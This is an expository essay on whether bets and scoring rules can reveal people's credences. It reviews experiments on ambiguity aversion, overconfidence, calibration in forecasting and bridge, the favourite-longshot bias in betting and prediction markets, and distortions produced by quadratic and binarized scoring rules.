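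| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer I to II and IV to III. Choosing I over II suggests that they think red is more likely than black. Yellow pays the same in III and IV, so the choice between those bets should also depend only on red and black, but choosing IV suggests that they think black is more likely. No set of probabilities fits both choices, whatever $100 is worth to the person choosing.

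According to Ellsberg, people are put off by ambiguity, which arises when their information is too scarce, unreliable or conflicting for them to trust any estimate of the odds. Someone can think that red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn and still feel that this opinion is a poor basis for action. Her bets then depend both on her credence and on how well supported she thinks it is.

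Ellsberg's evidence was informal, though later experiments confirmed the preference for the 50–50 urn. He asked colleagues to choose, and some, including the economist Paul Samuelson, chose consistently or said they would. Others chose inconsistently and kept their choices after thinking about the contradiction. They included Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms for rational choice those choices violate, so the pattern is hard to dismiss as carelessness.

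Most real uncertainty isn't about draws from an urn. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, found that dislike of ambiguity was a poor guide to how people bet on their own opinions. They proposed that people like to bet where they feel competent and dislike betting where they feel ignorant, even when they think the chance of winning is the same.

In one experiment, 55 students answered general-knowledge questions with four possible answers and stated how likely each of their answers was to be right. They then chose between betting on the answer and entering a lottery with the same chance of winning. A student who was 75% sure could bet on her answer or draw from a bag in which 75 of the 100 chips won. If her choice depended only on her stated probability, she would have no preference between the two. But students who were paid in cash according to their results bet on 29% of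 the answers they had rated at 50% or below and on 55% of those they had rated at 75% or above. When Heath and Tversky repeated the experiment with lotteries whose chance of winning was 6 percentage points higher than the stated confidence, students who were 75% sure still bet on their own answers 70% of the time.

Another experiment separated competence from confidence. Its 23 students rated themselves as knowing a lot about football and little about politics, or the other way round. They predicted 40 results and then ranked sets of three bets that they had implicitly judged equally likely to win: one in their strong subject, one in their weak subject and one lottery. They tended to rank the strong subject first, then the lottery, then the weak subject. But bets in the strong subject would have won least often, at 60%, compared with 64% for the weak subject and 69% for the lotteries.

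Heath and Tversky didn't ask for probabilities in their last experiment. This makes it hard to argue that the students' stated probabilities were wrong and their bets showed what they really believed, for example that the football fans were even surer of their football predictions than they had said. In the last experiment, some students at Stanford University named the sum that would be worth as much to them as a bet paying $15 if a statement was true, while others priced the same bet on the opposite statement.

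The median price of a bet that more than 85% of Stanford undergraduates receive campus housing was $7.50, and the median price of the opposite bet was $10. For a similar pair of bets about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the median prices were $3 and $7. One bet in each pair must win, so the two together are worth $15, but the median prices add up to $17.50 for Stanford and $10 for Las Vegas. Greater confidence in a statement should raise the price of one bet and lower the price of the other, but the students valued both bets more highly when the question was about Stanford, the more familiar subject. Over all twelve pairs of questions, they paid nearly 20% more, on average, for bets on familiar subjects. Different students priced the two sides, so these figures don't show that any one student was inconsistent, but they are hard to explain by belief alone.

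Heath and Tversky explain the preference by credit and blame. A football fan who wins can credit her knowledge, and if she loses she can call the result an upset. Someone who knows nothing about football gets no credit for a lucky guess and looks foolish if she is wrong. Each bet can therefore also bring pride or embarrassment, which a researcher doesn't control. Ambiguity matters too. In three later experiments, Moore (2010) and his co-authors separated the two influences and found strong evidence that each has its own effect.

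### Belief without bets

Some philosophers have argued that even an ideal bet could fail to reveal a person's credence, because having a credence is different from being disposed to bet. This objection goes further than those of psychologists, which a better-designed bet might overcome.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) imagine a Zen monk who believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2. He has beliefs of various strengths, but he is indifferent to everything that could happen to him. He doesn't prefer winning a bet to losing it, so no change in the odds would affect whether he bets. If such a monk is conceivable, then a credence can't simply be a disposition to bet.

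*When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (Bradley and Leitgeb 2006) describes people who want to win but should still not bet in line with their credences. In its Forgery example, someone tosses a fair coin and then offers you a bet that it landed heads. If it landed tails, the money on both sides is real, but if it landed heads, someone has secretly swapped all of it for perfect forgeries. You know about this arrangement but can't tell real notes from fake ones. The offer looks the same either way, so your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. Yet you should refuse the bet at any odds, because you can lose real money but can win only forgeries.

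The same idea has been applied to a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Suppose that on Sunday she bets £15 at even money on tails, and that each time she wakes she bets £10 at even money on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice. She loses £5 overall either way, so her bets form a Dutch book.

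She can avoid it by demanding odds of two to one on heads when she wakes, as she would if her credence in heads were 1/3. Christopher Hitchcock argued in 2004 that 1/3 must therefore be the right credence. Bradley and Leitgeb disagree. They argue that she has a reason to refuse the even-money bet even if her credence is 1/2, because she makes it twice when she is going to lose and once when she is going to win. Philosophers still disagree about Beauty's credence, but the Forgery example doesn't depend on who is right.

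A bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) point out in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* that whether a person accepts a bet depends on her credence after someone offers it, which may differ from her credence now. If a stranger offers her generous odds that the next card will be red, she has reason to suspect the deck. In an extreme case, a person who is 95% sure that she won't place a bet this year should pay nothing for a contract that pays out if she doesn't, because buying it would itself be a bet.

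An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by using real money, keeping the stake the same whatever the outcome, and choosing questions that the offer of a bet doesn't affect. Bradley and Leitgeb accept that bets normally match credences and only want to add a condition to the rule. Their examples are a much stronger objection to the idea that a credence is just a willingness to bet.

The best defence of Ramsey and de Finetti gives up that idea and keeps the rest. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, agrees that the betting account fails as a strict definition, and doubts that many people ever held it in the crude form that the monk refutes. What he defends is a connection between belief and preference. Suppose someone gives Sally a free ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. If U measures how much she values something, her credence is

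(U(ticket) − U(nothing))/(U($1) − U(nothing)).

If she values the ticket two-thirds of the way from nothing to a dollar, her credence is 2/3. Elliott concedes that real people probably don't follow this formula exactly. But nearly every formal theory of choice, including those designed to handle cases like Ellsberg's, uses something close to it, with corrections for attitudes to risk or ambiguity. He takes this as a sign that the formula "gets something fundamentally right" about belief.

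He also argues that a good account of credence that leaves out preferences would need another way to explain what makes a credence of 0.6 stronger than one of 0.5, and why numbers are a suitable way to describe the difference. Linking credence to preference provides one explanation, since a stronger belief makes a bet on the claim worth more.

Elliott argues that the monk is compatible with many views that tie belief closely to preference. One of them identifies a credence by the role it normally plays in guiding choices, so the monk can have a credence even though it guides none of his. This reply is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone who has only a person's bets to go on. Elliott explicitly leaves aside whether researchers can work out the strength of a belief by observing choices. To do that, they would still need to know how the person feels about losses, ambiguity and looking foolish.

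## Whether people who bet on their confidence are right often enough

A person who isn't afraid of losing or looking foolish can still bet badly, as Ruth, the invented forecaster, did. Researchers can use bets to learn how often people are right only if the bets match people's confidence and that confidence matches their accuracy. In experiments, people bet more when they are surer, although other things also influence their bets. How well their confidence matches their accuracy depends heavily on the task and on how much they have practiced it.

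### Betting more when surer

In 2003 the psychologist Adam Goodie published experiments in which each participant's own confidence set the terms of the bet. Goodie and Young (2007), in *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, describe the method and extend it. A student chooses between two answers, for example which of two American states has more people, and picks a band of confidence, from 50–52% up to 98–100%. Later a computer offers her a bet on that answer. She wins 100 points if she was right, and if she was wrong she loses

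100 × c/(1 − c)

points, where c is the midpoint of her band. Someone who is 75% sure risks 300 points. Someone in the top band, at 99%, risks 9,900 points to win 100. Refusing the bet costs nothing.

If the student is right with frequency a, accepting the bet earns her 100(a − c)/(1 − c) points on average. This average is zero if she is calibrated and negative if she is overconfident. Because of the division by 1 − c, the same overconfidence loses her far more points when she is nearly certain, as the table shows for a student whose accuracy is always 5 percentage points below her confidence.

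| Confidence | Points lost if wrong | Average result of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 65.5% | 190 | −14 |
| 75.5% | 308 | −20 |
| 85.5% | 590 | −34 |
| 94% | 1,567 | −83 |
| 99% | 9,900 | −500 |

Goodie found that students accepted more bets as their confidence rose. People in such tasks tend to be underconfident at the low end of the confidence scale and overconfident at the high end, so the students refused bets that would have gained them points and accepted the ones that lost them the most. He called this paradoxical betting. According to the University of Georgia Research Magazine, it was stronger among problem gamblers and people high in narcissism.

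The pattern would be odd even if nobody had lost points. Every bet was fair at the confidence the student had stated, so a student who cared only about expected points had no reason to prefer a bet at 99% to one at 65%. Perhaps students who stated high confidence were surer than they had said. Or perhaps they liked backing an answer they felt sure of, which would fit what Heath and Tversky found about football fans.

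Goodie and Young showed that people like betting on their own answers. Some of their students bet on their answers, while others bet on an apparently random draw. For example, a student in the second group who had been 75% sure of an answer was told she would win if a number between 0 and 100 came out at 75 or below. The computer actually settled the bet by checking whether her answer was right, so the two groups faced the same stakes and, on average, almost the same chances. Students accepted 76% of bets on their answers and 56% of bets on the supposed draw. In a later experiment with 185 students, the figures were 72% and 46%. Goodie and Young think people take more risks when skill can affect the outcome, even if they have yet to acquire that skill.

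A researcher who read credences straight off these bets would therefore get numbers that were too high. But confidence still had a strong influence. When Goodie and Young compared five topics, students bet most on the topics where they were most accurate, such as driving distances from their own town. At any given level of confidence, though, students on the easier topics bet no more often than the others. Their bets reflected accuracy mainly because their confidence did. (All this was for points, which were worth nothing outside the experiment, and the researchers dropped 30 of 705 students, some because they had accepted or refused every bet.)

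People's choices match their stated beliefs less closely when acting on a belief takes some thought. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (2008), the economists Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker had people play 14 two-player games. In each game, both players chose one of three options at the same time, and their payoffs depended on both choices. Players also stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each option. On average, players failed to choose the option with the highest expected payoff, given those probabilities, in almost half of the games. Choosing at random would have failed in two-thirds. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker suggest that people think harder about the other player's incentives when asked for a forecast than when choosing a move. If so, players may not have formed the beliefs they stated until they were asked for them.

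Investors have much more money at stake. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Stefano Giglio and colleagues surveyed wealthy clients of the fund manager Vanguard about their expectations and compared the answers with their holdings. Investors who expected the stock market to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolios in stocks. A standard textbook formula calculates the fraction of a portfolio to hold in stocks. It divides the expected return on stocks, minus the return on a safe investment, by the investor's risk aversion times the variance of stock returns. With a risk aversion of 4 and a yearly standard deviation of 20%, one extra percentage point of expected return should raise that fraction by 0.01/(4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points.

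Inattention seems to explain part of the shortfall. Investors who often logged in and traded responded more strongly, as did those who felt surer of their forecasts. A change in an investor's expectations didn't predict when she would trade, but did predict whether she would buy or sell when she traded. This is a problem for Ramsey's idea that people are betting all the time. Someone who has left her savings in stocks for five years is making a large bet on the stock market in his sense, but that bet may be very weak evidence of what she now expects. A bet that someone has to accept or refuse on the spot is better evidence, because habit is less likely to determine the choice.

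### Fifty to one

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to back extreme confidence with money. Participants answered factual questions with two possible answers and gave the odds that each answer was right. Many of the odds were 50 to 1 or higher, which means a credence of at least 50/51, or about 98%. After participants had given their odds, the experimenters described a game using a bag of 100 white poker chips and 2 red ones. For each answer a participant had rated at 50 to 1 or higher, the experimenters would draw a chip and put it back. The participant would pay $1 for each of those answers that was wrong and receive $1 for each red chip drawn.

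A red chip comes up once in 51 draws on average, so the game favours anyone who gets fewer than one in 51 of those answers wrong. People who believed the odds they gave should have expected to win, or at worst to break even. Loss aversion makes people more likely to refuse a bet, so it can't explain why they played, and anyone who agreed despite it must have been even more confident.

In Experiment 4 the game was hypothetical, and 39 of 42 participants said they would play. Based on the answers they got wrong, they would have lost an average of $3.64 each. In Experiment 5 the experimenters presented the game as real, and 13 of 19 participants agreed to play. Those 13 had rated 387 answers at 50 to 1 or better, and 46 of them (11.9%) were wrong. Calibrated people would have missed fewer than 2%. The players owed $46 and could expect to win about $7.60 from the red chips, an average loss of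 just under $3 each. The experimenters didn't collect the losses, but the players had no reason to expect this when they agreed to play.

People accepted the real game less often than the hypothetical one (68% against 93%), so the prospect of paying may have made some of them reconsider, though the samples are small and the two versions were separate experiments. Even so, people who had time to reconsider and thought they would lose real dollars still stood by answers that were wrong six times as often as their odds allowed. They were badly calibrated but sincere, at least by the standard of the betting test.

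Experts can do even worse. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from specialists. In 1988, for instance, he asked experts on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, reports that experts who called themselves at least 80% certain were right 45% of the time. When their forecasts turned out wrong, many said they had almost been right, or that nobody can predict politics.

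*Betting on own knowledge* (Blavatskyy, 2008) summarises the case of critics who suspect that the overconfidence found in this research comes from the choice of questions. People tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% of the questions right, and calibrated or underconfident when the questions are easier. An experimenter looking for interesting questions may also pick ones on which a sensible rule of thumb fails. For example, the better-known of two cities is usually the larger, but someone who relies on this will do badly on a list of exceptions. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues found much less overconfidence with representative questions, and a later comparison of 35 sets of representative questions with 95 other sets supported their finding, even after allowing for difficulty.

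The results of Goodie and Young fit this criticism. They drew pairs of states and cities at random, and in the experiment with 185 students, average confidence was 76% and average accuracy 75%. Their other experiments ranged from about 4 points of underconfidence to 11 points of overconfidence. But they excluded a few students for being radically over- or underconfident, which makes those averages look better. Even when average confidence matches average accuracy, people can still be wrong far too often when they say they are 99% sure. Fischhoff and his colleagues found this problem at that level of confidence, which is also where Goodie's bets were ruinous. Fair questions reduce overconfidence on the whole, but they don't guarantee that a person's near-certainties are safe to bet on.

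### What a real stake changes

Caplan thinks Tetlock's experts would have moderated their claims if they had had to bet on them. He jokingly put the probability of this at 75%. His evidence was an experiment in Hoelzl and Rustichini's *Overconfident* (2005). Students about to take a vocabulary test voted on how to award a bonus. Under one scheme, the top half of the group on the test would win it. Under the other, each student would roll a die and win on a 4, 5 or 6. Any student who thought she would finish in the top half should have voted for the test.

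The experimenters varied whether the test was easy or hard and whether the bonus was real or imaginary. A majority voted for the test in three of the four conditions, but only 39% did when the test was hard and the bonus real. In that condition, students who said they expected to beat the group's average were also no longer reliably more likely to vote for the test. Hoelzl and Rustichini concluded that choices change from overconfidence to underconfidence as a task becomes unfamiliar, and that the change is significant only with real money at stake.

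But a vote of this kind is about rank, and it can mislead even when everyone is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 people each try one practice question before voting. If the question is easy, all 50 people in the top half might get it right, along with 25 in the bottom half. Those 75 people vote for the test, each with a credence of 2/3 that they are in the top half, and 50 of them are. If the question is hard, perhaps only 25 people get it right, all from the top half. The other 75 each have a one in three chance of being in the top half, so they vote for the die. An observer who expected a 50–50 split would see overconfidence in the first case and underconfidence in the second, though nobody has made a mistake. Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra made the general argument in 2011, and it applies to both the underconfidence and the overconfidence that Hoelzl and Rustichini reported.

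Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeated Hoelzl and Rustichini's hard, paid condition online with German speakers. He suspected that people had liked the die because everybody could win with it, so he gave one group a lottery with a fixed number of winners. In that group 72% voted for the test, about the same as the 74% in the group with the original kind of lottery. Both figures were well above the 39% that Hoelzl and Rustichini had found.

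This is less of a contradiction than it looks, because Protte's test turned out to be easier. He used word analogies from the American SAT, partly because people can't easily look them up. Participants solved an average of 12.8 out of 20, compared with about 7 in the original hard test. Their scores on the practice questions also seem to have influenced the vote, much as the example with 100 people would suggest. Of those who got all three practice questions right, 83% voted for the test, compared with 44% of those who got one right and 10% of those who got none.

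Protte also asked people to predict their scores. They were modestly overconfident, expecting 13.9 right answers, about one too many. Predicted and actual scores had a correlation of only 0.24, so the predictions were poor at separating high scorers from low scorers. And 41% of those who did *not* expect to beat the group's average voted for the test anyway, some of them because they preferred the result to depend on their own performance. Benoit, Dubra and Romagnoli, in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found that people have this preference when betting on themselves to do well, but dislike betting on themselves to do badly. A choice between their own performance and a lottery therefore tends to make people look more confident than they are.

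Blavatskyy removed the comparison with other people. His 48 students in Zurich answered ten general-knowledge questions, each with five possible answers, and then chose between two ways to try to win 50 Swiss francs. They could have one of their ten answers drawn at random and win if it was right, or they could draw one of ten numbered cards and win if its number was no higher than n, which was shown on the screen. The experimenter had secretly set n to the number of questions the student had got right, so both options gave the same chance of winning. A student who had seven right answers but thought she had only five would choose the cards, because they offered seven chances in ten.

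Thirty-one students (65%) took the lottery, 14 (29%) bet on their answers, and three pressed a button to say that the options were equally good. Blavatskyy classes the 31 as underconfident. Dislike of ambiguity could also explain their choices, since the lottery's odds were known, but he measured it separately and found it no more common among students who took the lottery than among those who bet on their answers. That check is weak with only 48 students. The method also can't measure how underconfident anyone was, because a student who thought her chances were just below seven in ten counts the same as one who thought she had no chance.

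Other results go the opposite way. *Calibration and incentives* (Krawczyk and Wilamowski, 2022) describes a 1997 experiment in which Frank Yates and colleagues compared the confidence people stated in their answers with the value they put on a gamble that would pay if the answers were right. The Americans were overconfident when they stated their confidence and more overconfident when they valued the gambles. The Chinese participants were more overconfident overall, and real gambles made no difference to their overconfidence. So a stake can make people more cautious, less cautious or neither. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which result is typical, but they give little reason to expect that money alone will make people's confidence match their accuracy.

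### Forecasters who find out quickly

Some people are well calibrated without betting anything. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain in the 1970s and found that it rained on close to 70% of the days given a 70% chance. The other probabilities matched the frequency of rain about as well. The forecasters had spent years estimating the probability of the same kind of event, and they learned the outcome within a day or so.

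Gideon Keren found something similar among bridge players in *Facing uncertainty in the game of bridge* (1987). Bridge is a card game for two pairs that begins with an auction, in which one player, the declarer, commits to winning at least a certain number of rounds. After the auction, Keren asked players how likely the declarer was to succeed. Experts were almost perfectly calibrated, and amateurs were overconfident.

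Quick feedback is not enough to make bridge players' confidence accurate, since amateurs also learn within minutes whether they were right. Krawczyk and Wilamowski collected 2,318 forecasts from 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw. Only about 75% of the contracts that players thought all but certain to succeed did so, while about 40% of those they thought all but impossible succeeded. Average confidence was 69%, and forecasts barely differed between the declarer, who plays the hand, and the opponents trying to defeat her. This suggests that the main problem was neither faith in one's own skill nor wishful thinking, since either should have made the declarer more hopeful than her opponents.

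At two of the tournaments, the researchers drew three players at random and paid each up to 200 zloty (about 46 euros), depending on the Brier score of her forecasts. At the other two, three randomly drawn players got 100 zloty regardless of accuracy. Paying for accuracy made no reliable difference to the errors. The incentive may have been too weak, as Krawczyk and Wilamowski concede, because each player had only a small chance of being paid and nobody explained the scoring in detail. Still, if the amateurs had made these errors only through carelessness, one would expect payment to reduce them somewhat.

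Feedback probably helps most when people can compare it with a definite forecast. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on fifty days can count how often it rained. Bridge players seldom put a number on a contract's chances, even to themselves, so an amateur who remembers that a hand "should have worked" has no forecast to compare with the result. Keren's experts didn't usually write down probabilities either, but they had played a lot and played well, and judging a contract's chances is a large part of playing well. Foreign-policy experts have neither the weather forecaster's record nor the bridge experts' practice. Their questions are rarely alike and may take five years to settle, and by then they can usually find an excuse for a wrong forecast.

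### Long shots and favourites

Racetracks and prediction markets allow a test on a much larger scale, with people who chose to bet and lost their own money when they were wrong. The oldest finding is the favourite–longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less on average than bets on likely ones. In 1977 Mukhtar Ali compared the odds in more than 20,000 horse races with the results. According to *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026), he found that the betting overstated the chances of horses unlikely to win and understated those of the favourites.

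Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for the same bias on Polymarket, a large online prediction market. Their data cover 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. For each purchase with a known outcome, they calculated what the buyer would have earned by holding the contract to the end.

Whether bettors are right often enough depends on how their results are averaged. A single event on Polymarket, such as the 2024 presidential election, can contain dozens of contracts, one for each candidate. The researchers averaged the results by weighting every dollar equally, then every contract, then every event.

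| What counts equally | Return on purchases below 10 cents | Return on purchases at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.30% | +0.28% |
| Each event | +4.09% | Positive |

Long shots lost money in the first two rows and made money in the last, because they did worst in events with many contracts and in events that attracted the most spending. The largest loss is also the least certain, since its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The bias was clear in politics and cryptocurrency, but long shots made a profit in sports.

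Returns can make a small error in probability look large. If buyers of an 8-cent contract lose 19% of their money on average, the contract pays out about 6.5% of the time, so the price is only 1.5 percentage points too high. If buyers of a 95-cent contract gain 0.83% on average, it pays out just under 96% of the time. Both errors are much smaller than that of the players who missed 12% of the answers they had rated at 98% or better.

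Betting prices vary in quality, however, and their usual bias is sometimes reversed. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) notes that earlier research on American baseball and ice hockey found favourites overpriced and long shots underpriced. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found in 2013 that calibration also changes as the outcome gets nearer. In political markets on Kalshi, an American exchange, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that larger trades were associated with more compressed prices, meaning prices too close to 50 cents. This finding does not support the idea that the largest bets are the best calibrated.

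Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that some accounts buy long shots month after month. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past preference for long shots made 27% of the next month's purchases below 10 cents. But they did no worse per dollar than others buying at those prices, and the losses on long shots appeared at every level of trading experience. Misjudged probabilities, a taste for large prizes and differences in information all remain possible explanations.

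### How a price can be right when the traders are wrong

A market price can be calibrated even if no single trader is. Suppose ten traders have $100 each and care only about expected money. Six are 95% confident in a claim, and four are 5% confident in it. The six will put all their money into contracts that pay $1 if the claim is true, and the four will put all theirs into contracts that pay $1 if it is false. If the first kind of contract costs 60 cents, the six can buy 600/0.60 = 1,000 of them. The opposite contract then costs 40 cents, so the four can buy 400/0.40 = 1,000. The two totals match, so the market settles at 60 cents.

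Suppose that the traders face many claims, always split in this way, and that 60% of the claims come true. The price is perfectly calibrated, even though six traders are overconfident by 35 percentage points and the other four give a 5% chance to things that happen 60% of the time. Their errors are in opposite directions, and trading balances them. The price could still be wrong, as it would be if 80% of the claims came true. But then the six would make money and the four would lose it, and this shift of money would raise the price.

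The price can also stay the same when the average opinion changes. If the six optimists had a credence of 0.65 instead of 0.95, they would still think 60 cents is cheap and spend everything, so the price wouldn't move, but the average credence would fall from 0.59 to 0.41. The economist Charles Manski used a model of this kind to show that you can't infer the average belief from the price when traders disagree. You can infer only that people who think the chance is above 60% hold 60% of the money.

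The same reasoning can produce a favourite–longshot bias without any biased traders. Suppose a horse really has a 90% chance of winning, and traders with equal sums of money have credences spread evenly from 0.80 to 1. On average they are exactly right. The price p has to be the point at which the share of traders with higher credences equals p itself, so

(1 − p)/0.2 = p,

which gives p = 1/1.2, or about 83 cents. The favourite is 7 points too cheap, and a contract on its losing costs 17 cents when it should cost 10. A trader at 0.80 thinks the horse is overpriced at 83 cents and buys that contract, and her dollar buys far more of them than a dollar spent on the favourite does. Her side therefore has more weight per trader. So a racetrack's long shots can be too expensive although the crowd has no general tendency to overrate them, and researchers can't infer the psychology of bettors from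 prices alone.

Real markets also give some traders more influence than others. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite work by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026), who identified a small group of persistently skilled traders on Polymarket and found that prices tended to become more accurate after they traded. If a few traders know when a price is wrong and have the money to act on it, the others can be quite badly calibrated without making the price much less accurate.

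In *Confidence, Self-Selection and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2022) studied how much it matters who chooses to bet. They used betting markets, auctions and committees, with 15 classic problems on which people make reasoning errors. If people who make an error feel unsure and bet little, they distort the price only a little, because most of the money comes from those who got the problem right. But some wrong answers feel as certain as right ones, and the people who hold them bet just as much.

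## Whether payment rules can isolate belief

A bet or a market price depends on what people believe, but also on how they feel about money and on who chooses to take part. Experimental economists have tried to isolate the belief, usually by asking for a probability directly and paying by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the honest answer has the best expected result. In some experiments, however, people reported what they knew less accurately when they could see what each answer would earn.

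### Why the quadratic rule rewards the truth

The oldest of these rules turns the Brier score into money. A person reports a probability q that some event will happen. She gets 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if it happens and 1 − q² dollars if it doesn't, so she starts with $1 and loses the square of her error. If her credence is c, her expected payment is

c[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − c)(1 − q²).

As q rises, this changes at the rate 2c(1 − q) − 2(1 − c)q, which simplifies to 2(c − q). Raising the report earns more while q is below c and less once q is above it, so the best report is c. Multiplying out the expected payment gives

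1 − c(1 − c) − (q − c)²,

in which only the last term depends on the report. A report 10 percentage points away from her credence costs her 1 cent on average, and one 20 points away costs 4 cents.

In his lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy follows Leonard Savage in treating such a rule as a menu of bets. Reporting 100% amounts to taking a free $1 bet on the event, reporting 0% to taking a free $1 bet against it, and reporting 50% to taking 75 cents for certain. If the menu had only those three items, someone who cared only about expected money would take the 75 cents whenever her credence was between 25% and 75%. Adding more bets to the menu narrows the range of credences that fit her choice.

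Some plausible payment formulas reward people for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose someone reports a probability q for an event and receives q dollars if it happens and 1 − q dollars if it doesn't. If their actual credence is 60%, they would expect to earn 52 cents on average by reporting 60% and 60 cents by reporting 100%.

The quadratic rule has a different weakness, which is that risk aversion can distort reports. At a credence of 80%, an honest report pays 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it doesn't. A report of 70% pays 91 or 51 cents. It earns a cent less on average, but the bad outcome is 15 cents better, and a cautious person may well prefer that. If she values money in proportion to its square root, her best report is about 74%. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, points out that a risk-averse person can remove the risk by reporting equal probabilities.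 A researcher who sees a report near 50% therefore can't tell whether the person is unsure or avoiding risk.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Researchers can make the payments tiny, or they can measure each person's attitude to risk and correct for it. The most popular solution is the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Hossain and Okui describe a simple way to run it in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). A computer calculates the person's error, draws a random number and awards the prize if the error is smaller than the number. If the error is squared and the number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a person who reports a probability of q has a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning if the event happens and a 1 − q² chance if it doesn't.

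A binarized scoring rule uses the formula of an ordinary scoring rule, such as the quadratic rule, to set the chance of winning a fixed prize instead of an amount of money. Since the only possible results are the prize or nothing, anyone who wants the prize should try to make it as likely as possible, whatever she feels about risk, and she does that by reporting her credence. Hossain and Okui found that reports were closer to the true probabilities under this rule than under the quadratic one.

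The rule still assumes that people can combine their uncertainty about the event with the chances in the lottery to get a single overall chance of winning. According to Healy, experiments outside scoring rules give little support to this assumption. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) notes that the rule also assumes the person has no other stake in the outcome. A football fan who would enjoy an $8 prize more after a victory has a reason to overstate her team's chances, because doing so makes her more likely to get the prize if the team wins.

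### When people can see what each answer pays

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule by asking students in Pittsburgh to report a probability that was already on their screens. The students saw a red urn and a blue urn and read the chance that the computer would select the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. They then used a slider to report how likely it was that the selected urn was red. They did this in ten rounds, with a prize of $8.

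The researchers told all the students that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but varied how much else they told them about the payments. One group of 60 saw their chance of winning at each slider position if the urn was red and if it was blue. A second group also had a calculator that combined the two into an overall chance. A third read a short description of the procedure without any figures for the chances, and a fourth got no details. The researchers counted any report that differed from the stated chance as false.

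| What students knew about the payments | False reports, all rounds | When the chance was 50% | When it was not 50% | Not 50%, and false toward the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each answer | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| The same, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description without figures | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

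The students who knew least about the payments reported the most accurately. Among students with full information about the payments, 85% gave at least one false report, and the average false report was off by almost 17 percentage points, so most weren't slips of the slider. Students without the payment details used the same slider and answered the same question, but their errors didn't lean toward 50%. Confusion about the task can therefore explain some of the false reports, but not the fully informed students' shift toward 50%.

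A fifth group started without the details but learned after each round the chance of winning that their answers had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Experience with the payments made these students less accurate, though it should have made them more accurate if they had only needed practice.

The rule charges very little for an error, as the case of an 80% chance shows:

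| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |

With an $8 prize, a student who believes there is an 80% chance that the urn is red loses 8 cents on average by reporting 70% instead. The lower report raises her chance of winning by 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and reduces it by 5 if the urn is red. If she doesn't weight those changes by how likely each urn is, she will think the lower report is better. Some students may have understood that it lowered their average winnings and still preferred to have a decent chance either way. One wrote afterwards that staying at 50% would win the $8 three times in four, whichever urn the computer selected.

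A better formula can't remove this temptation to understate confidence because, as Healy observes, it follows from rewarding the truth. Someone with a credence of 80% thinks the event is four times as likely to happen as not. A small reduction in their report must therefore add four times as much to the payoff if the event doesn't happen as it takes away if the event does. If it added more, they would expect to gain by lowering the report, and if it added less, by raising it. The imbalance grows as people become surer, so it is largest for the near-certain beliefs that researchers on overconfidence most want to measure.

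Risk aversion doesn't seem to cause the false reports. Danz and colleagues measured it separately and found that it predicted neither false reports nor the pull toward 50%. They estimate that, away from 50%, about 38% of the false reports came from the task itself, 25% from failing to combine the two chances, and 37% from some other feature of the payments. The split is rough because it assumes that the calculator eliminated all failures to combine the chances.

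Because repeating a known number is an odd way to express a belief, the students also gave estimates after seeing one and then two balls drawn from the selected urn. These questions required judgement, and few students in any group got them exactly right. But when the evidence pointed moderately toward one urn, students with full information answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for students without the details.

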